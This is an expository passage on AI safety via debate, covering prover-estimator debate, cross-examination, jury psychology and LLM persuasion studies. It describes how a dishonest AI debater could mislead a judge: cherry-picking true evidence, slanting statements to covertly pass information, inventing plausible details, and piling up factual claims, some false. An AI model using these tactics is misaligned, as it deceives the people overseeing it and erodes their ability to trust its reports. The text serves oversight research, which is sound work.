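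Genuine evidence can still mislead if a debater chooses it carefully. Irving and colleagues tested this with two programs, one honest and one lying, that argued over which digit a hidden image showed. The programs took turns revealing bright pixels, which they couldn't fake, to a third program, the judge. The judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge guessed any wrong one. With four pixels, the honest program's win rates under the two sets of rules were further apart, at 85.2% and 59.7%.

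Committing to one answer made lying harder because the liar could not change the story to fit the pixels. The same rule would stop a debater from blaming the connector, then the battery, then the wiring as each explanation failed. But even with the rule, the liar won about one game in nine by showing only true details.

Honest debaters also have this freedom to select. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that a debater can slant its statements slightly without hurting its chance of winning. Each slant may be tiny, but over many rounds the debater can use them to tell the judge more and more about another matter of its choosing. A rule that guarantees true details and a correct verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge gets a fair picture.

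### Cross-examination

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work from 2019 that introduced cross-examination into debate. Cross-examination is meant to stop debaters from making a vague claim and deciding later what they meant. The opponent can question a copy of the debater that knows nothing about how the debate went after the claim. If a debater says that the technician "dealt with" the battery, the opponent can ask the copy whether this means replacing it or only disconnecting it. The copy doesn't know which meaning will turn out to be more convenient, so it can't choose its answer on that basis.

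Cross-examination could also catch some inventions. Copies of a debater that had read a real work sheet should agree about what it said, and copies of an honest debater that hadn't seen one should agree that they don't know. Copies of a liar might each invent a different answer. But because they are the same model, they could easily invent the same answer if they all give the most typical one.

Asking for more detail is less promising. Irving and Askell note that a judge could ruin the photograph game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. The honest player can list what is in the image, while a human liar struggles to make things up so quickly. Irving and Askell regarded this as a flaw in the experiment, because an AI debater might not have the same difficulty.

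### Narrowing the dispute

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate narrowing with a debate about a large change to a computer program. The critic says one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The code's author traces through the function to defend it. The critic then disputes a single step, which depends on a code library, and the code's author cites the library's documentation. Finally, the critic says the company uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

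*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a debate a judge needs to inspect. It measures this as the smallest number of bits of the transcript needed to settle a question correctly, and finds that this number can be very small even for complex tasks.

Narrowing a debate to one part of an account uses the conjunction rule against a liar. The story of the hurried technician is false if any part of it is false, so the opponent has to disprove only one. However, the core claim may be true even if a detail is wrong. If the judge rules for anyone who finds an error, an opponent could win by attacking a trivial detail of an otherwise true answer.

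Irving and colleagues suggest asking debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. A debater might give the loose connector 90%, the battery change 80% and the hurry 50%. The opponent then gains nothing by showing that the hurry is doubtful, so they have to argue about the connector or the battery.

Narrowing has a more serious weakness when nobody can find the false part. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters would know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither could say which. If the opponent has to pick the false range to win, it will probably lose.

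### Putting a price on each part

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for this situation. One debater, the prover, defends an answer to a yes-or-no question. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities. In outline, the steps are:

1. The prover answers yes or no.
2. The estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The more probability this leaves for the prover's answer, the larger the prover's first reward is on average.
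3. The prover says whether the estimator's number is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller parts.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
5. The judge's software compares the probability for the whole question with what the parts imply. If the prover was right about the direction of any gap, it gains the size of the gap on average and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover was wrong, it pays the estimator.
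6. The prover picks one part, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

The rewards grow from one round to the next, so an honest prover that finally catches the estimator in an error gains more than it lost earlier.

In the alarm example, the question might be whether a hurried technician left the connector loose while changing the battery at 9:40 pm. The earlier probabilities were 0.05 for this whole story and 0.25 for the loose connector alone. An estimator that found the story convincing might give the whole story 0.40. If its later estimates for the parts imply a probability of 0.05 that all of them are true, a prover who said 0.40 was too high gains 0.35 on average, before the adjustment for the round.

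Under the conjunction rule, the estimator could defend the 0.40 only by giving every part a probability of at least 0.40. It would have to raise the loose connector's probability well above 0.25, and the prover could then choose the connector for the next round. Committing the conjunction fallacy therefore puts the estimator at a disadvantage, whichever number it tries to keep.

Extra detail also lowers the prover's chance of earning the first reward. If the estimator gives accurate probabilities, answering yes to the full story earns that reward 5% of the time. If the question had been only whether the connector was loose, answering yes would earn it 25% of the time.

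The same pricing deals with a false part that nobody can find. Suppose that a story has five parts and both debaters know that exactly one is false. The estimator can give each part an 80% chance of being true and the whole story no chance at all. If the prover picks a part at random and says that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the other time:

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

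The prover gains nothing on average, even though the estimator never found the lie. This requires the estimator to estimate how likely the parts of a story are to be true together. If five parts were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the whole story would have a 33% chance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, on nearly all questions, an honest prover whose argument meets two conditions can earn at least a certain average reward, whatever the estimator does. They also proved that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If a prover is right 70% of the time, an estimator can hold it to about 70% of that amount. Training can therefore favour honesty even though the estimator doesn't know where the lies are.

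One condition is that the prover can answer every part of its own argument correctly. The other, called stability, is that the conclusion doesn't depend too delicately on the parts. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ρ is a number the designers fix in advance, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. An honest prover whose only argument is unstable may lose, but a dishonest one doesn't gain from this. The method therefore errs on the side of rejecting claims. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

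The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The computation the estimator needs can also include a factor that grows eightfold with each part in a split, reaching about 33,000 for five parts and more than a billion for ten. A prover would therefore have to divide a long story in several small steps.

### Rejecting fragile stories

Li and colleagues turned stability into a rule that a debater can enforce. One debater splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive to errors. If the objection is correct, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part until a person can judge it.

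They measure sensitivity with the same number, ρ. If a false claim passes the test, checking one of its parts at random finds a false part with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Suppose a debater says two-thirds of the published papers support a claim, and everyone agrees to accept the majority view. If the majority doesn't support it, the debater must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it cited in favour. Checking one of those cited papers at random therefore exposes the lie at least 25% of the time, so ρ is 4. If the debater says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50.

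A story that needs all of its n details to be true has a ρ of n, so each added detail makes it more fragile. With a limit of 4, the judge would reject any account that depends on five details, however convincing it sounded. An argument from separate pieces of evidence is much less fragile. If any two of a photograph, a work sheet and a repair bill would establish that the connector was loose, ρ is only 1.5. If the connector was not loose, at least two of the three must be false, so checking one at random exposes a false one at least two times out of three. A debater who knows that the technician was to blame would do best to leave out the technician's hurry and present the photograph.

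The chance of catching a lie shrinks as a debate goes deeper. If ρ is 4 and there are two rounds of splitting, the chance is at least 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. Repeating the debate 47 times would raise it to at least 95%. Li and colleagues proved that no method that uses human judgment only by asking for verdicts can need fundamentally fewer checks. Their guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, because under it honesty is the best strategy on every question and against every opponent.

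The rule will also reject some true accounts. A mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, so a long proof looks as fragile as a long story. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with computer-checked proofs and use debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

Both methods assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. That is reasonable if the question is whether the maintenance file contains a work sheet for that evening. It is much less safe if the question is whether the technician was in a hurry, because the judge has nothing to look up and may rely on how easy the scene is to picture.

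## How people judge competing accounts

In a jury trial, as in a debate between AI systems, two sides with opposite aims address people who did not see what happened and must decide whom to believe. Psychologists study such decisions with mock trials, in which participants read or hear a case and give a verdict. Because the researchers write the case, they can change how one side tells its account and keep everything else the same.

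### How jurors turn evidence into a story

Evidence reaches a jury out of order and with gaps, because each witness saw only part of what happened. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the story model, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a sequence of events, fill the gaps with their own guesses about causes and motives, and choose the verdict that best matches the resulting story.

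Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe three things that make a juror confident in a story:

- Coverage is how much of the evidence the story explains.
- Coherence is how consistent, plausible and complete the story is.
- Uniqueness is the absence of another coherent story.

A complete story has motives and plans that connect its events, which makes it more convincing than a story whose events are connected only by coincidence. But completeness conflicts with the conjunction rule. Adding that the technician was in a hurry makes the story about the alarm more complete and also less probable. Coverage, or how much of the evidence a story explains, is a better reason to believe it. If the judge has seen a muddy footprint under the alarm, a story that includes a visitor explains it, while a story about a power fault doesn't.

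Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, first interviewed people from jury pools. Those who chose different verdicts had built different stories from the same evidence but understood the possible verdicts in the same way. In a second study, participants took a memory test after deciding. They were more likely to "recognise" sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard. Neither study could show that the story came first, since people might have picked a verdict and then built a story to justify it.

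Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested this by making one side's story easier to build. They gave 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution and 50 for the defence. Each side's sentences came either in the order the events happened (story order) or in the order the original witnesses gave them (witness order). The table gives the percentage of students who chose a guilty verdict.

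| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Changing only the order of the evidence moved the guilty rate by as much as 47 percentage points. With only about 32 students in each group, the exact figures are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. When both sides used the same order, the guilty rate was about 60%, whichever order that was. The advantage one side gains by telling a story apparently disappears when the other side tells one equally well.

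In later experiments by the same researchers, story order affected verdicts even though participants remembered the evidence equally well, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to easier recall. The story model best described people who gave a single judgment at the end, while those who gave a judgment after each block of evidence seemed to adjust a running total. A debate judge who states a probability after every turn might therefore be influenced less by which side has the better story.

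In the 1987 experiment, students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdicts than the other students. This fits the model poorly, because if a second coherent story reduces confidence in the first, these students should have been unusually unsure. Perhaps people feel surer of a decision when the case is easy to follow, even when that is true of both sides.

The experiment is fairly encouraging for an honest debater. Putting evidence in chronological order adds no claims, so it makes the account easier to follow without making it less probable. The speaker who suspects a power fault can describe the evening from the first log entry to the last and still say that the log doesn't establish the cause.

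In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that jurors give too much weight to a story's consistency and plausibility and too little to the credibility of its sources and the strength of each inference. They suggest that trial judges should give juries more guidance on assessing sources and inferences. When they observed four trial judges working through two of their cases, the judges still built stories, but they spent much more time than jurors on credibility and tended to compare the case with earlier ones they remembered. Four people are too few to show that training explains the difference.

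Hastie and Pennington also qualify their conclusions. Most of their research concerned criminal trials, they had not studied cases likely to provoke prejudice or strong emotion, and a few of their mock jurors did not follow every step of the model.

### What a detailed story can cost

In the 1995 murder trial of the former football player O.J. Simpson, detail worked against the side that offered it. According to Hastie and Pennington, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of how the police had investigated the murders. The defence then found many small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions of what they had done. The defence lawyer's rambling opening statement seems to have been partly a way to avoid committing to details too soon.

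The jury acquitted Simpson. Some jurors' later remarks suggest that their doubts came from gaps in the prosecution's story rather than from a definite belief in another one. Jurors also set aside evidence that Simpson had been violent towards his former wife. That evidence might have mattered by itself, but jurors saw no link between the violence and a motive for murder, so they could not fit it into the story.

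Hastie and Pennington call their analysis speculative, and a single trial can't show what caused a verdict. The rules also favoured the defence, which needed only to raise a reasonable doubt. A debate judge has to choose the better-supported answer, so they may forgive a false detail that would have helped acquit a defendant.

The same trial suggests that plausibility depends on who is judging. Hastie and Pennington believe that African American jurors found it easier to accept that the police had planted evidence, because more of them had experienced police misconduct or knew people who had. The two researchers don't consider this an unreasonable bias, since nobody knows how common such misconduct is. A debater who knows something about the judge's experience could choose details to match it, whether or not they are true.

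### Witnesses who remember trivial things

In the story-order experiment, each side's facts stayed the same whatever order they were presented in. In other mock trials, one witness gave details that the opposing witness did not.

In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) reported two experiments on how detailed testimony affects mock jurors. In the first, a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, participants' judgments of which side was more credible and how much each was to blame depended partly on which side's testimony was more detailed. In the second, a robbery and murder case, more detail from the prosecution's witness affected judgments of guilt. Some participants said that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory of both the details and the offender.

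Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 study in which Bell and Loftus used trivial details in conflicting testimony. The prosecution's witness said that the defendant had committed a crime in a shop, and the defence's witness said that it was somebody else. Depending on the version, the defence's witness also said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

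When nobody asked the prosecution's witness about the sweets and the drink, it had no significant effect if the defence's witness named them. In another version, somebody asked the prosecution's witness about them, and the witness couldn't remember. The guilty rate was then 47% if the defence's witness had been vague and 6% if the defence's witness had named the items. Participants who heard the details thought that the defence's witness had a better memory for the culprit's face.

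It may be wrong to infer that a witness who remembers minor details is more likely to have identified the right person. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, in which people who identified a culprit correctly were less accurate about minor details of the scene. A witness studying a face has less attention left for the rest of the scene.

The Milk Duds neither explain the crime nor make the culprit look more like anyone, so the effect differs from the one in the Linda problem, where the detail has to fit Linda's description. Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) give more direct evidence of this difference in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*. They asked 50 students what people typically buy in a convenience store. Another 283 students read about a robbery with two conflicting witnesses, whose testimony contained typical details, unusual details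 or none. When only one witness gave details, participants thought better of that witness, whether the details were typical or unusual. The details seem to have raised trust in the witness, as in the models of source reliability, rather than making the event easier to believe.

Other researchers found no effect. Bell reports that minor details did not significantly affect how honest people seemed in four 1994 studies by Bell and Jones. In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (1994), Jones varied the amount of trivial detail, how good the witness's memory was and how confident the witness was. Detail had no effect on judgments of guilt or on how accurate, competent or consistent the witness seemed. A strong memory combined with high confidence did affect verdicts.

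These results don't directly contradict the 1989 study. Bell and Jones measured honesty, while the earlier effect seems to have depended on beliefs about memory. In the thesis, participants had other information about the witness's memory, so they may have learned little more from trivial details. Still, the null results make it hard to treat trivial detail as a reliable way to win. Its largest effect appeared when the opposing witness admitted to not remembering.

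Suspicion also changes how people respond to detail. *The impact of a statement* (Freedman, Adam and colleagues, 1996) reports three studies of how detail affects judgments of guilt. When the speaker's honesty was not in question, adding detail made a statement more influential over a broad range. When the speaker might have been lying, a moderate amount of detail had the most influence. A debate judge usually has reason to suspect at least one side, so a dishonest debater might do better with a few well-chosen details than with many.

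The 1989 result suggests a way to use those details against an honest opponent. The speaker who blames the technician could say that a green van was parked by the gate, then ask what colour the other speaker thinks the van was. An honest speaker may have to answer "I don't know". That answer might be evidence about an eyewitness's memory, but neither speaker in the alarm case is an eyewitness, so it isn't evidence about who is right about the alarm. The honest speaker should point this out and ask how their opponent knows the van's colour.

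### When a model supplies many facts

A language model can supply far more details than a witness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps models persuade people, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards one of 707 assigned positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

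The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. In one, they instructed the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. In others, they instructed it to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as it could. The facts-and-evidence instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than that simple instruction. In a follow-up to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

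The researchers then used a language model and professional fact-checkers to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with an additional 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight strategies.

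The study's evidence linking the number of factual claims to persuasion is correlational. The experiment randomly assigned which conversations got the instruction to use facts, so it shows that the instruction made the model more persuasive. But it did not randomly assign the number of claims, and the instruction may have changed other things, such as the tone or how expert the model sounded. Still, the pattern appeared in several comparisons. For example, a training method that made open models more persuasive also made them state more facts.

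Making more claims often meant making more false ones. Across all the conversations, an automated checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with human fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. The table compares the facts-and-evidence instruction with the other strategies for two of the most persuasive models.

| Model | Claims rated accurate, other strategies | Claims rated accurate, facts and evidence |
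|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

With the facts-and-evidence instruction, this version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in an average conversation, of which more than nine would have been false. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which about two would have been false.

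The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use made-up information. It made more false claims than it did under the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence, but it was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no evidence that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive. The falsehoods could be a side effect of trying to state so many facts.

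However, the test of made-up information was weak. The instruction to invent things raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to show how persuasive a largely invented case would be. Even if a false claim is no more persuasive than a true one, a dishonest debater with few true claims on its side could still strengthen its case by adding false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would produce conversations with an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

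In all these conversations, nobody argued back. An opponent who checked three of the 22.5 claims at random would find at least one false claim about 66% of the time:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66

At the average rate of inaccuracy, the figure would be about 41%. The most persuasive style would therefore be the easiest to catch, if the judge cared about a false supporting claim. But an opponent with room to answer three claims would leave about 19 unanswered, and the judge might still be impressed by the number of facts.

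The study also measured opinions on political issues, many of which have no agreed right answer. It shows that conversations full of factual claims change minds, but not that they make people choose a false answer over a true one.

### Debates about detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rhetoric when the other side can reply and the right answer is known. They used four short detective stories about minor crimes and mysteries, such as a stolen diamond necklace. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story.

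Each debate had six turns. Both sides first described the case using facts that suited them, then made their accusations, and finally answered each other. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but could not invent any.

For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate. They then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to use a rhetorical technique, leaving the other side's words unchanged. There were four techniques, each used for the culprit's accuser and for the innocent suspect's accuser, with two versions of each:

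4 stories × (1 + 4 techniques × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

In the main analysis, 369 people each judged one debate and were offered a small bonus for a correct answer. Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early point and measured everything else against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
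| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty kind of argument, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added another supporting reason, with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, although verbosity came close (p = .052). Each technique had only about 75 participants. The differences between the techniques could easily be chance, so there is no good reason to think that verbosity works better than the others.

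Verbosity is the technique most like adding a fitting detail, but the resemblance is limited. The extra reason rested on real facts from the story, and a second piece of evidence can justify changing one's mind. The core claim, "Fiona took the necklace," is also the same whether a debater gives one reason or two, so judges who found two reasons more convincing did not break the conjunction rule. The experiment doesn't test what happens when a debater invents the second reason.

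The researchers also selected the debates for their effect. Six language models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers generated a new version unless at least one switched to the side using the technique and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore come from techniques that had already worked on a model, not from ordinary rhetoric. Training could have a similar effect, though, because it would also keep whatever persuaded the judge.

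The average may also hide a difference between the two speakers. Judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time in ordinary debates, 66.9% when the first speaker used a technique, and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point shift is half the gap between the last two figures, and most of it seems to have come from techniques helping the second speaker. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this could be chance.

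Speaking order may have mattered more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. However, each order was used for two stories, and no story was tested in both orders, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of the gap.

Overall, only about 52% of the judges identified the culprit. In the ordinary debates, about 51% did, which is no better than chance. The rhetorical techniques can't explain the poor performance in those debates, because neither side used them. The experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped or hurt.

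### Pockets and heel marks

Of the 242 judges who gave explanations in English, 77% of those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right (43 of 56), compared with 46% of the others (86 of 186).

Most of this difference comes from a story about a necklace that disappeared from a bed during a party. The debaters accused two guests. Fiona, the real thief, wore high heels that left deep marks in the carpet, and Colonel Barrow wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence in this story, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse, with 63% right compared with 76% of the others. Only three people relied on it in the remaining two stories, where judges generally did worse, and that alone would make physical evidence look more useful than it was.

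The necklace story still shows how people can mistake a detail that helps them imagine a crime for evidence of who committed it. The pockets in the colonel's suit make it easy to picture him stealing the necklace, and many judges who chose him had reasoned this way. But he would have worn the same suit even if he had never entered the bedroom. Heel marks beside the bed are much more likely if Fiona went in. Both details are true and fit an accusation, but only the heel marks help to tell the two suspects apart.

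Relying on physical evidence did not protect people from the techniques. Those who relied on it chose the side using a technique 69% of the time, about as often as those who relied on who had the opportunity. Even the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Neither debating experience nor familiarity with detective stories helped.

About 30% of the judges correctly said which side was using a rhetorical technique. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but they were no better at identifying the culprit (52% against 51%). This makes sense because the techniques helped the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so a judge who marks down every long or jargon-filled argument will sometimes mark down a true one.

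### Why debate can still help

Other experiments have found that debate improves people's judgments. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, people answered questions about a long passage they had not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between people who had read it, compared with 74% after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

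In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues studied claims about which people already have strong opinions. They found that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after talking to one. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped people when a single adviser did not, although judges were still wrong more than four times in ten.

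These results are compatible with the 8.6-point shift because they come from comparing debate with a single adviser or with no help, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without a rhetorical technique. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without help and 80% after an ordinary debate. If only the dishonest debater used a technique, and it lowered the judges' accuracy by 8.6 points, they would still be right about 71% of the time. If both debaters used it equally well, the effects might cancel out, as they did when both sides of the murder trial used story order.

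A technique therefore matters only if it helps the dishonest side more than the honest one. Both sides can use jargon and careful ordering, but only a dishonest debater can invent detail. An experiment that gives each technique to both sides equally, as the detective debates did, can't measure this advantage.

The tasks also differed. In the reading experiments, the passage usually settled the question, and debaters could show the judge quotations they could not fake, so the judge could see when no quotation supported a claim. In the detective debates, the judge had no passage to check and could not ask questions. The facts also allowed more than one interpretation, and the innocent suspect was the one readers of the original story had found most suspicious.

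The alarm case could resemble either task. If the debaters can show the judge the maintenance file, a missing work sheet might settle the matter, as a quotation does. If they have only an inconclusive log and two possible causes, the judge is in much the same position as the people who had to choose between the colonel's pockets and Fiona's heels.

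## Whether language models make the same mistakes as judges

Each person in the detective experiment judged a single debate. Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge in training is often another language model, as it was in Kenton and colleagues' work on mathematics problems. If that model overrates details that fit the story, training will reward debaters for adding them, even if they would not fool a person. Model judges also matter outside training. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use them for scientific peer review, marking student assignments, content moderation and hiring.

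### The conjunction fallacy in language models

Early chatbots often failed problems like Linda's. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 rated a woman as more likely to be an artist who likes to read than to be an artist in 18 of 20 attempts, and 10 of 20 people made the same choice. Larger and newer models did better on questions about probability and belief. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues put ten such questions to models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two.

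But the Linda problem and its answer appear all over the internet, so a model may get it right only because its training data included it. Changing the wording is one way to test for this. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a model that picks an answer from a list and gives each option a probability, without writing text. They used one version based on the original problem and one edited version. Both asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group.

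Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times and the edited version incorrectly all 500 times. Its average confidence score for the wrong answers was about 95%. With two options, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the chosen option, so this corresponds to a probability of about 97%. Each set of 500 answers came from repeating one question, so the result compares only two questions.

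The researchers therefore wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong 54% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. It was wrong 60% of the time when the longer statement came first and 48% when it came second.

Memorisation could explain the perfect score on the original problem, but Imperatrice and colleagues point out that their results don't prove it. Jev also gave perfect answers to eleven of the new conjunction problems and to reworded versions of three well-known verbal puzzles. It can evidently handle some unfamiliar wording, but users can't easily tell in advance which wording will work.

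*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of memorisation. A 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues had changed names and added irrelevant material to conjunction problems without making them easier. Malek and colleagues instead made small changes to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. Their version of the Linda problem states that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is certain to be true.

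OpenAI's o1 model chose "bank teller". Its explanation called the question a version of the Linda problem and recited the conjunction rule, although neither option was a conjunction. The other puzzles caused similar trouble:

| Model | Original puzzles answered correctly | Trivial versions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
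| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

When the researchers moved 64 of the trivial puzzles to a new setting but kept the logic, every model did better. For example, o1's score rose from 50% to 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 55% to 66%. This suggests that the models had made mistakes partly because the trivial puzzles resembled the famous ones.

The way the researchers selected the puzzles probably exaggerated the difference. The instructions for writing a trivial version were to keep changing it until large models got it wrong. For the new settings, the researchers instead rewrote any puzzle that the model helping them could not solve. The explanation o1 gave for its answer about Linda is therefore better evidence of memorisation than the scores are.

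Jev broke the conjunction rule where it applied, while o1 used the rule where it didn't apply. A correct answer to the original Linda problem is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid the conjunction fallacy when it reads a well-told story about a warehouse alarm.

### Results for more recent models

In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) avoided the wording of famous problems by reusing an experiment about the 2020 US presidential election. Shortly before the vote, people had estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states and combinations of states. GPT-5 later answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of a participant of a given age, sex, education and home state. The researchers let it see only its seven most recent answers, to roughly imitate human memory.

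| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments that broke the conjunction rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that ranked the combination above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments that ranked the combination below one of its parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Correlation between mistakes with "and" and with "or" | .03 | .97 |

GPT-5 made about a third as many conjunction mistakes as people did, and almost never ranked a combination above both its parts. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that one mechanism produces GPT-5's mistakes with both "and" and "or". Arithmetic may account for much of the correlation between the two kinds of mistake. In a race between two candidates, "Biden wins Ohio or Michigan" is the opposite of "Trump wins Ohio and Michigan". GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a single state almost always added up to 100%. If it was equally consistent about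 combinations, every "and" mistake about one candidate would create a matching "or" mistake about the other.

The election questions have no character sketch or motive, so they test consistency more than resistance to a good story. A mistake of one percentage point also counts the same as a mistake of 30. GPT-5 was trained on data from after the election, so its answers may reflect knowledge of who won.

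*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 20 new character sketches, which made its test resemble the Linda problem more closely. One sketch describes Tomasz, who goes hiking nearly every weekend and keeps a list of the birds he has seen. The models estimated the probability of statements about the characters. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave a 2% probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

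In one condition, a model gave all its estimates for a sketch in a single reply. In another, it judged each statement in a separate conversation, without seeing its other answers. Separate conversations raised the estimate for the longer statement relative to that for its unlikely part, by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 3.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These shifts are below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, but two points is a large shift for a statement with a probability of 2%.

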